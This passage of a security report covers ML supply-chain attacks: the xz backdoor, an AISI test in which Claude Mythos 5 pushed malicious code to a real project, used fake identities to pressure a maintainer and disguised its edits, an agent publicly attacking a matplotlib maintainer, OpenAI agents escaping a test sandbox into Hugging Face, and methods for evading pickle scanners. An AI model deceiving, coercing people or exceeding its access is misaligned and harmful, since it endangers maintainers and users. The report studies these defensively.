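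Andres Freund, a Microsoft employee who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident while investigating slow performance on a machine with Debian's unstable edition. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should have. The logins also caused errors in a memory-checking tool. Freund traced the problem to liblzma and published the finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Distributions went back to older versions within hours. The harmful versions had reached the development editions of several major distributions but few production systems.

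Removing every copy has taken much longer. In August 2025 the security firm Binarly found that at least 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing them, still contained the backdoor. Some were Debian's own, which its developers chose to leave up as historical records, arguing that nobody should run such old development builds.

### Why a compression tool matters for machine learning

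xz Utils is not machine-learning software, and nothing suggests that Jia Tan had any interest in machine learning. The case matters here because machine-learning software runs on top of libraries like this one. Python's standard library uses liblzma to read and write .xz files, so the library is present beneath most of the Python packages described so far. A firm that lists its dependencies with pip won't see it, because it usually arrives with the operating system. Cesarano and Monperrus's package count misses most libraries of this kind too.

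The method used against xz would also work higher up the stack, on a small file parser or text-processing library with one tired maintainer. A training framework with dozens of paid engineers may depend on such a library. In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that xz might not be an isolated case, because they had seen similar approaches to JavaScript projects. They told maintainers to look out for "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" of maintainer status by people the community hardly knew.

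That description also fits many keen newcomers. NumPy, as noted earlier, promoted a contributor after six months of good work, and this is how healthy projects find maintainers. Jia Tan's record was longer, so a project that judges people only by their contributions would have had no reason to turn Jia Tan down.

### States as attackers

Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the campaign fitted the pattern of APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Others pointed out that any state or well-funded private group could have done it. The attacker could choose any name, including one that suggests Chinese origin, so a project that screened its contributors by nationality would have been checking an invented identity.

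Investigators have linked other attacks on open-source projects to a state. *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 29 July that Amazon had connected one group backed by North Korea to four compromises since 2025. The operation was larger than previously known.

Compromises cluster partly because projects share maintainers and credentials. If Amazon is right, they also cluster because one group can attack project after project, and its methods probably improve with practice. Attribution like this usually depends on technical overlaps between attacks, such as shared servers or reused code. These overlaps can be good evidence that the same people carried out several attacks, but they tend to be weaker evidence of which government those people work for. For a firm that uses the software, knowing that the attacks are linked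 is more useful than knowing which government is behind them.

### An AI model puts pressure on a maintainer

People spent more than two years running the fake personas in the xz campaign. In July 2026, an AI model tried a cruder version of the same tactic within a few days.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's August incident report, in 10 of 122 runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine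 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

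The attempt failed because a maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code, but in an isolated environment built for examining such code. AISI (2026) concluded in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm. In its earlier report, AISI was more concerned about how close some of the attempts came to succeeding, and observed that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

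Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue.

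After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, it took the repository's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human developers now keep such a file, including in machine-learning projects.

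The researchers then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models were among the best behaved, but they suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect this. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

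These percentages measure attempts in cybersecurity exercises with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often a coding assistant would do anything similar in ordinary use. AISI found no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing. I think the more important result for maintainers is that when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as the difficulty of creating a GitHub account. Routine measures like account checks may therefore protect projects more than people recognise, though they may become less effective as models become more capable.

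An AI agent has already pressured an open-source maintainer outside a laboratory. In a review of how AI agents misbehave, Anthropic (2026) recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a community-maintained charting library used in much machine-learning research, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. The change was not reported to be malicious, but the tactic would work equally well for a malicious one.

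### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who wins a maintainer's trust gains access to one project. Breaking into a hub could give access to far more, because people who download models mostly trust the hub to deliver what the author uploaded.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that made one of the company's data-processing machines run code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but not whose system it was.

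The system belonged to OpenAI, which wrote in its technical report that its models had escaped an isolated test environment while trying to solve an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, and that nobody had intended them to attack anyone. An unreleased research model carried out much of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents also reached at least one other company, the cloud provider Modal Labs, according to Fortune (2026).

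Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realized it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because someone had used them in an attack.

The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Most importantly for people who rely on the hub, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered a public model, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. When it made the announcement, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached data belonging to partners or customers. It advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

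These findings are reassuring but limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the case, points out that a company can show that no unauthorised package shipped without showing that the intruder lacked the access to ship one. Similarly, finding no bulk extraction of data in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that no data left. The agents were after a test result, and we don't know what someone with the same access who wanted to tamper with models could have done.

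An attacker could have changed a model's weights even in a safetensors file. A checksum supplied by the hub is little help in detecting this if the attacker can change the checksum too. A firm that had recorded its models' checksums before July, and stored them somewhere other than the hub, could have compared them with fresh downloads afterwards. This check takes little effort and works against tampering at the hub whoever the attacker is, but it doesn't help with a model that the firm first downloads after an intrusion.

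Stolen access tokens are the other risk. A user's token may open private models, and one with write access lets a thief replace a model under its owner's name, as a stolen publishing token does on PyPI. In an earlier incident, in 2024, Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored on Spaces, its service for hosting applications. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reported that the company revoked the affected tokens but did not say how many people were involved.

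### Which attacks needed a lone volunteer

Of these cases, the xz attack depended most on a maintainer being unpaid and alone. Collin had no colleague to ask for a second opinion and no employer to find a replacement, and the attacker offered the help the project needed. Collin followed the usual advice for an overworked sole maintainer, which is to recruit a second, but the person he recruited was the attacker. Requiring two people to approve every release would have helped only if the second person was genuine, which is hard to establish when someone is prepared to run a handful of fake accounts for years.

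The same plan probably wouldn't have worked in the same form against a company, since companies interview people and check their documents. But US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who got remote jobs at American companies under false identities. An employer has some advantages over Collin, such as other staff who review the newcomer's work and the ability to limit what one person can publish, though companies sometimes relax those limits, as LiteLLM did.

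The Mythos 5 attempt required only a person who reviews code from strangers, and companies that run open-source projects employ many such people. Whether reviewers are paid probably matters less than how much time they have, because a reviewer with 200 proposals waiting is more likely to approve a bad one. Still, one attentive person stopped this attack.

matplotlib's maintainer was perhaps more exposed than an employee would have been. When a company rejects a contribution it can do so in the company's name, and it has lawyers and a press office to deal with the consequences. A community maintainer usually refuses under their own name. If publishing attacks on maintainers becomes cheap, some will presumably find it easier to say yes, or to give up reviewing strangers' code at all.

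The Hugging Face intrusion succeeded against a company with a security team, and the attacker did not need to win a maintainer's trust. The weakness came from a hub's basic function of accepting and processing files from the public, so a volunteer-run hub would have had the same problem. Money mattered more once the intruder was inside, because a handful of volunteers would have struggled to match any part of the company's response. Hugging Face used AI tools to pick out the suspicious activity, and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) set out the technical findings eleven days after the first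 announcement.

So better-funded maintainers would have made the xz attack harder, and would have made little difference to how the Hugging Face intruder got in.

### Did open code catch the xz attacker?

Defenders of open source point out, with good reason, that the xz attack was caught by an outsider, Freund, who worked for neither xz nor Debian. Because the code was public, Freund could trace a slow login to liblzma, compare the release archive with the repository, and publish the evidence for others to check. The mailing-list archives were public too, so within days people had reconstructed how Jia Tan gained control, including the dates of each suspicious account's complaints. A customer who noticed the same delay in closed software could have done little more than report it to the supplier.

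Attackers broke into the build process of SolarWinds, a company that sold closed-source network-management software, and sent customers a backdoor in official updates from March 2020. The security firm FireEye discovered it that December while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. The backdoor had gone undetected for about nine months, compared with 34 days for the one in xz. Two cases can't establish whether backdoors are found sooner in open or closed code, and the SolarWinds attackers were careful to avoid detection, but the comparison doesn't favour closed code.

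However, openness helped the investigation much more than the discovery. As far as anyone knows, nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, though anyone could have read the archives for those 34 days. Freund found it because it slowed down logins. If the attacker had written it more efficiently, Freund would have had nothing to investigate. Badly written malware also exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. The timing of the discovery mattered too, because Canonical was about to release a test version of Ubuntu 24.04, an edition it supports for years. It delayed that release by a week to rebuild everything. If the discovery had come two months later, the backdoor could easily have been on production servers already.

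"Luck" needs some care, though. It was lucky that Freund in particular noticed, but many other skilled people were running the same test systems. Suppose each of N such people has a chance q of noticing something odd and following it to its source. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^N,

the same formula that gave the chance of at least one compromise among many dependencies. With q at 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 people, it comes to 63%. With 10,000 people it is over 99.9%. (Both values of q and N are illustrative.) On this view xz was the kind of accident that a large community of capable users can expect to have fairly often, and open code raises q because it lets people finish an investigation they have started.

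The calculation fails when the backdoor has no symptoms, because q is then close to zero for every user and adding more users hardly helps. The result is also much less favourable for small projects, where N might be 20. I think the reply is therefore about half right. Openness gives decent protection against clumsy attacks on popular software, but rather little against careful attacks on obscure libraries, unless somebody deliberately examines those libraries.

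A backdoor in a model's weights would be harder to find than the one in XZ Utils. Freund was able to trace a half-second delay to a particular build script. A backdoor in weights need not slow anything down, and a user who noticed strange output would have no script to trace it to.

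## Measurements: unsafe models on public hubs and in the software that loads them

Anyone with an account can upload a harmful model to a public hub. Hugging Face scans uploads and puts warnings on suspicious files, but developers can still download and use them. To measure how far such models spread, Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) named in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories.

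Flagged models also spread in other ways. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them, or trained them further for their own purposes, and published the 419 resulting models. On Hugging Face's Spaces service, 1,239 applications referred to a flagged model. And 111 of the GitHub repositories also published a total of 185 software packages, mostly container images.

How worrying these numbers are depends on the criteria for flagging a model and on whether the code that names a model ever loads it.

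### What earns a model a flag

Reports on this subject often fail to distinguish between models whose file format could run code, models that a scanner has flagged, and models that somebody has shown to be malicious. These groups differ enormously in size.

Pickle is the best-known format that can run code, but there are others. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five widely used frameworks. TensorFlow's SavedModel format and Keras's older format both allow arbitrary code by design. Keras's newer format blocks it by default, but the user can turn this off.

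Pickle's share of the hub has fallen sharply. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, from around 2023, found pickle in more than 80% of the models it evaluated. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 (9.3%) contained a pickle-based model.

The two samples are not directly comparable. Qin and colleagues left out older models, which people keep using for years, so pickle's share of the whole hub is probably above 9.3%. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, given that safetensors is now the hub's default. Large companies also published pickle files that year, including OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and OpenAI's most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

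A flag is a scanner's judgement about a particular file. Nguyen and colleagues took their flags from a database built by the security firm Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses alongside its own. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the firm treats a model's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible policy for deciding what to block, but it means that the 16,977 flagged models are not necessarily all attacks.

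The database entries reflect this policy. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *biohub / scldm_cd4*, the entry for a single model, lists the result as "Unsafe" and the reason as "PyTorch Model Arbitrary Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time". It includes no judgment on whether the author meant harm.

The number of flags also depends on the scanner's threshold. In an early scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 (0.8%) that could run code when somebody loaded or used them. By April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models (3.7%). Nguyen and colleagues' list, taken from the same firm's database nine months later, is only a third as long, at about 0.8% of the hub. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes models the firm considered merely suspicious.

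### How many flagged models are malicious

The software security company JFrog (2025) analysed every model that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. Many had been flagged for using `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but the YOLO image-recognition models use it harmlessly, to find their own components as they load.

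JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. But Qin and colleagues, who are academics, got a similar result from a much smaller sample. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the popular repositories they studied "unsafe", most of them YOLO models. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. They also inspected 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious.

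Finding no malicious files among 706 puts a rough limit on how common they are. If a share p of such files were malicious, the chance of drawing 706 clean ones would be

(1 − p)^706,

which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.42%. So it would be surprising if more than about 1 in 240 files of this kind were malicious. The calculation treats the files as independent, though, and they aren't, because one repository often holds many similar files. It also says little about obscure models, or about the 8,838 pickle files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or "caution", which the researchers did not check by hand in the same way.

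If 4% of the 16,977 flagged models were malicious, a very rough estimate for the whole hub would be 680 malicious models, or about 1 in 3,100 of the 2.1 million on Hugging Face. The 4% is based on JFrog's false-alarm rate for a different scanner's flags. The estimate also leaves out malicious models that scanners miss, such as one JFrog found with a "safe" label that fetched a second, malicious model when it loaded. In an earlier search, JFrog had flagged around 100 worrisome models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. My best guess is that the known malicious models number in the hundreds, and that the tens of thousands in some headlines are mostly models that could run code.

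Some models labeled "malicious" are harmless. One of JFrog's examples opens the Windows calculator, a traditional way for security researchers to prove, without doing damage, that they can run a command. Qin and colleagues dropped one supposedly malicious model from a test set they had assembled from earlier studies, because they inspected it, ran it in isolation and found it benign.

The risk to users depends on which models developers load, as well as on what share of models are malicious. Even if that share is low, one harmful model with a convincing name could reach thousands of people.

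### What a name in a file shows

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name. This misses private code, which includes most of the software that companies write for themselves. It also misses programs that assemble the name while running, and anyone who downloads a model by hand and loads it from a local folder. The researchers therefore consider their figures a likely lower bound on exposure.

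These counts are a lower bound on mentions, but many of those mentions put nobody at risk. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Many of those repositories are probably copies of Hugging Face's diffusers library, whose tests use the model. Other mentions may be in unused functions or in projects abandoned years ago.

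To study how developers use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, or 16% of the original 5,040 repositories. For counting software that might load a flagged model outside of tests, 817 is a better starting point than 5,040, although it excludes programs in other languages. It is impossible to tell from public data how many private projects to add.

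### One classifier, from hub page to container image

Apart from Hugging Face's test model, the flagged model that appears most often is the sentiment classifier mentioned earlier, which labels text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. lxyuan's hub page for the model, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, explains how to reproduce it by training a small model to imitate a larger one. The training log, from May 2023, shows a standard script saving the weights as a pickle file, which was normal at the time. The page's example code passes the model's name to the `pipeline` function, so a developer can run the classifier by copying a few lines.

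Nguyen and colleagues found 594 mentions of the model in 449 repositories, including spark-nlp, a well-established text-processing library. They reported 655,000 downloads. An earlier version of the hub page showed about 1.9 million in one month, so the lower figure is presumably also monthly. While downloads fell, the number of models derived from it rose from 15 to 24, and the number of Spaces using it rose from 52 to 82.

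The 24 derived models had 11,925 downloads, more than half the downloads of all 419 models in the study that were derived from a flagged model. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors. Malicious code in an original pickle file would run on the fine-tuner's machine, but the derived model would not usually contain it, because fine-tuning loads the old weights, adjusts them and writes a new file. A backdoor in the weights, however, can survive fine-tuning. The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 derived models.

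Five repositories also publish container images, which Nguyen and colleagues say contain the classifier. Their main example is activepieces, a TypeScript tool for automating office tasks that names the model in its Hugging Face plugin. TypeScript has no built-in way to open a Python pickle file, so the plugin most likely sends text to Hugging Face's servers and gets a label back. In that case, the image contains the model's name but not its weights.

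Even a Python program that names the classifier may never open the pickle file, because the hub page also lists a safetensors version and the transformers library normally chooses safetensors when it is available. The study at one point calls flagged models like this one "confirmed malicious artifacts", but it describes no harmful payload in the classifier. The evidence fits an ordinary, widely used model saved in an old format.

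The case does show that warnings about a model do not reliably reach the projects that use it. If somebody found real malware in the classifier, Hugging Face could put a notice on its page, but the 449 projects would not be notified automatically. GitHub alerts developers when a package they depend on has a known vulnerability, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models.

### What developers check before loading

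To see how developers handle flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues replaced every flagged name in the 1,156 files with the same placeholder. They then converted each file into a graph that records where each value in the program goes and which conditions control what happens to it. An algorithm searched these graphs for patterns that contained the placeholder and recurred across projects, and kept the 50 most common for each framework.

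This produced 809 patterns, or 195 after the researchers removed those contained in larger ones. They sorted these into four types, in which developers passed the name directly to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, passed it through their own function, or loaded the model only under some condition. The conditions were practical, such as whether the program had already downloaded a copy. None of the patterns checked the file's checksum or who had made it.

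Some projects may make such checks even though none appear among the common patterns. If only a handful of developers verified checksums, their code would be too rare to reach the top 50. The method may also have hidden model pinning, one of the simplest precautions, because the researchers discarded most of the text strings in the code before searching. Developers pin a model with a text string, so the pin would probably have been missing from the graph.

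According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guidance, checking an author's signature shows where a file came from, but not that it is safe. Checking a package's attestation has the same limit.

The researchers also looked more closely at 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model, and found that 553 did so in a way that would expose the user to the problem the scanner had reported. In 272 of these, the developer had used a loading function that, according to the study, offers no relevant safeguard. In another 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow models. Separately, 48 of the places that used transformers let the model's author supply extra code to run.

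The result of 553 out of 554 partly reflects the study's strict definition, which counted a safeguard as missing if the developer had not asked for it. Current software sometimes applies one anyway. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default restricted what pickle files can do. Some of those 553 places would therefore be safer than the count implies on a machine with an up-to-date version of PyTorch, but not on one with an older version.

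Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built on many frameworks call the same few Hugging Face download functions, which suggests that repairs would do the most good there. If the maintainers made these functions block flagged models or warn about them, they could protect thousands of projects whose developers will never read a security notice.

### Code that arrives beside the weights

Safetensors removes code from the weights file, but other files in a model repository can still contain it. Researchers often upload Python files that describe a new model design when the transformers library doesn't yet support it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came with such files. To use them, a developer sets an option called `trust_remote_code` to true, and the library then downloads the author's code and runs it with all the developer's permissions.

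*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) counted repositories with custom code on five hubs. It found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.7% of its models, and 9,358 across OpenCSG and ModelScope, two other large hubs. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had only 42 repositories between them, but all of those relied on custom code. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The totals are probably a little high, because they include any repository that had a file with a name typical of custom code, such as `tokenizer.py`, whether or not the model needed it.

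They then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run when somebody loads a model, and examined those with four automated tools. The Hugging Face results show that a count of warnings can easily mislead.

| Tool | Repositories with a finding | Most common finding, as a share of all the tool's findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement, an ordinary way to check an assumption in Python (78%) |
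| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | Data resembling a file format for 3D drawings (83%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | A way of mixing NumPy with PyTorch code (42%) |

Siddiq and colleagues reported no confirmed malware. Although 7% of these repositories matched rules in YARA, a malware-detection tool, they concluded that the matches mostly identified unusual types of file. Semgrep's findings deserve more attention, because about a third of them concerned pickle files and another tenth concerned `eval`, a function that runs text as code. An attacker might exploit these weaknesses, most of which were probably introduced by researchers working in a hurry.

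The study can't show that the code is clean, either, because its tools look for known patterns, which a competent attacker would avoid. The researchers also tried several scanners that people use on models, including Hugging Face's own pickle scanner, and these found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. That is only slightly reassuring, because the scanners mainly examine model files and do little to check the Python files next to them.

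Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face ran extensive automated scans of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution before publishing it, which is manageable for 16 repositories but would be impractical for two million. None of the hubs provided a full sandbox, an isolated environment that would stop a model's code from reaching the rest of the user's machine.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about these options. Many developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read descriptive information about the model, and didn't realise that it runs code. Others understood the danger and refused to turn the option on, so they copied the model author's files and edited them by hand. This lets them read the code first, but they miss later fixes.

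Some developers instead asked for the maintainers of the main libraries to build each new design into the library itself, so that users would run code a maintainer had reviewed rather than code from a stranger. But maintainers would have to review the code, and at the April 2025 peak people were uploading more than 160 repositories with custom code every day. Many of those must have been variants of the same few designs, so maintainers could cover much of the demand by adding the popular ones. Users of the rest would still have to decide whether to trust the author.

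## Experiments: whether scanners and safer formats stop a malicious model

A developer who doesn't know whether to trust a model's author can still scan the file or limit what it can do when it loads. Since 2025, several research groups have tested both defences. Most scanners caught most of the malicious models collected from Hugging Face, but few of the files that other researchers built to evade them. Restricted loaders blocked every malicious file in the tests, along with many harmless ones. Neither defence can detect harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

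### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file is in effect a short program. Python runs it on a simple machine that keeps a stack, a pile of values from which each instruction takes its inputs and on which it leaves its result. To rebuild part of a harmless model, the machine works roughly like this:

1. It reads the name of a function, such as the one PyTorch uses to rebuild an array of numbers, then imports that function and puts it on the stack.
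2. It puts the function's inputs on the stack, such as the size of the array.
3. It calls the function with those inputs and puts the finished array on the stack.
4. It attaches the array to the model, and hands over the model when it reaches a stop instruction.

Whoever writes the file chooses the function named in step 1 and its inputs in step 2. If the function runs operating-system commands and the input is a command, step 3 runs that command with all the user's permissions. This happens before the model has loaded, and the file can then load a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

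Qin and colleagues explain that pickle instructions can also alter objects already in the program's memory. An early instruction can then change what a later one refers to, so a scanner that checks each instruction separately may misinterpret both.

Other formats can also let a malicious model run code, though less directly. A modern Keras file describes the model's layers in JSON, a plain text format that holds no code. But Keras creates Python objects that match the names in the file, so the file's safety depends on how well Keras checks those names.

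### Four kinds of defence

A scanner reads a model file without running it and examines the functions the file names. ModelScan flags names on a denylist of known dangerous functions, while Fickling flags everything that isn't on an allowlist of known safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two approaches.

A restricted loader checks a model file against a list of allowed functions as the file loads, and stops if the file uses any others. PyTorch's version, called weights-only mode, has one fixed list. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a loader that makes a separate list for each library by analyzing the library's source code to find which functions its models need. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds, and the loader adds about 2% to loading time.

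A third approach is to load the file on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing and watch what it does. A fourth is to use a format without code, such as safetensors, though the model's author may still supply code in other files.

### Tests on malicious models from Hugging Face

For the PickleBall test set, Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. They made two of the malicious models themselves and took the other 82 from earlier searches of Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues later tested their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, including nearly all of the PickleBall set. DITTO traces what a pickle file would do without executing the risky steps, then uses a language model to assess whether the behaviour looks like ordinary loading.

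| Tool | Type | Missed (PickleBall test) | False alarms (PickleBall test) | Missed (DITTO test) | False alarms (DITTO test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | not tested | not tested | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Scanner | not tested | not tested | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Scanner | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.7% |
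| ModelTracer | Watches loading | 47.6% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |

Each group's tool did well in a test that the group itself designed. ModelTracer missed many malicious models because it looks for only a few kinds of activity, such as opening a network connection, and ignores models that read or overwrite files.

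PyTorch's loader rejected 95 of the 252 harmless models (37.7%), all from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. It loaded all 157 models from the other 12 libraries. YOLO models made up a quarter of the sample, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many of them the researchers included. Kellas and colleagues also found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model the loader would reject.

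A firm that uses none of those four libraries could therefore turn on weights-only mode with little disruption. But a firm that uses flair may have no protection even if it believes the mode is on, because flair's maintainers turned it off in the library's loading function to keep their models working. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, but only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO version.

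The scanners' miss rates in the DITTO test exclude files that a scanner could not read. ModelScan could not read 218 of the 1,051 files. Its 8.4% miss rate means it missed 7 of the 83 malicious files it read. The test had 92 malicious files, so ModelScan must have failed to read the other nine. If a firm treats unreadable files as clean, the miss rate is 16 out of 92, or 17%.

False alarms matter a great deal because malicious files are rare. Let p be the share of files that are malicious, m the scanner's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged file is malicious is then

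p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

If 1 file in 1,000 were malicious (an illustrative figure), then at the rates in the table a flag from DITTO would be right about one time in 8, one from ModelScan one time in 54, and one from PickleScan one time in 288. People who see 287 false alarms for every real one will probably stop reading them. Hugging Face's users are in a similar position, since its scanner had put a "caution" label on 2,998 of the 8,859 pickle files in the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied.

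DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. The results above are with the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs with the default model, the language model described harmless behaviour but still called the file malicious. An attacker could also write text into a file to mislead the language model. The researchers tested only one such file, which DITTO caught.

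### Files built to get past a scanner

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, looked for gaps in four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's hosted version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. They found three classes of weakness.

- **Packaging the scanner does not open.** Machine-learning frameworks can load pickle data from inside many kinds of archive and compressed file. The researchers found 22 such routes in five frameworks, and all four scanners missed 19 of them entirely.
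- **Errors in the scanner.** Some malformed files make a scanner stop before it reaches the harmful part. Of nine such faults, seven worked against every scanner.
- **Dangerous functions under unfamiliar names.** Python and its common libraries contain many functions that can do the same damage as the ones on a denylist. The researchers found 133 they could use. The best scanner missed 89% of them and the other three missed nearly all.

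The researchers searched for functions the scanner would not recognise, so the 89% figure does not estimate how much real malware it misses. An attacker can do the same search, though, and a language model wrote most of the researchers' working examples.

Some of the weaknesses are hard to fix. Protect AI updated its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000, and Keras's maintainers fixed the route reported to them. Nvidia fixed one of two routes in its NeMo framework but put off fixing the other for a year because a fix would have made the software unusable. The team behind TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, considered the reported behaviour an intended feature. More than a year later, Qin and colleagues tried seven of the packaging examples on the latest versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the three could scan any of them.

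Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and shows the most severe result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks on six flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for sharing models made with the scikit-learn library. Details of the flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never finished checking a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe" although none of its scanners supported the Skops format they used, so a "Safe" label can mean that no scanner was able to check the file. Hugging Face also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because it contained a Lambda layer, which holds custom Python code, even though that code did nothing.

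### Flaws in loading modes presented as safe

Keras has a setting called safe mode, on by default, which is meant to stop Lambda layers from running code. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it:

- Keras did not check strictly enough which Python functions a file could name as layers. Version 3.9 restricted the names to trusted modules (CVE-2025-1550, where a CVE is a numbered public record of a vulnerability).
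- A file could misuse functions within those trusted modules, including one that switched safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906).
- When a user loaded a model in Keras's older file format, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without any warning (CVE-2025-9905).

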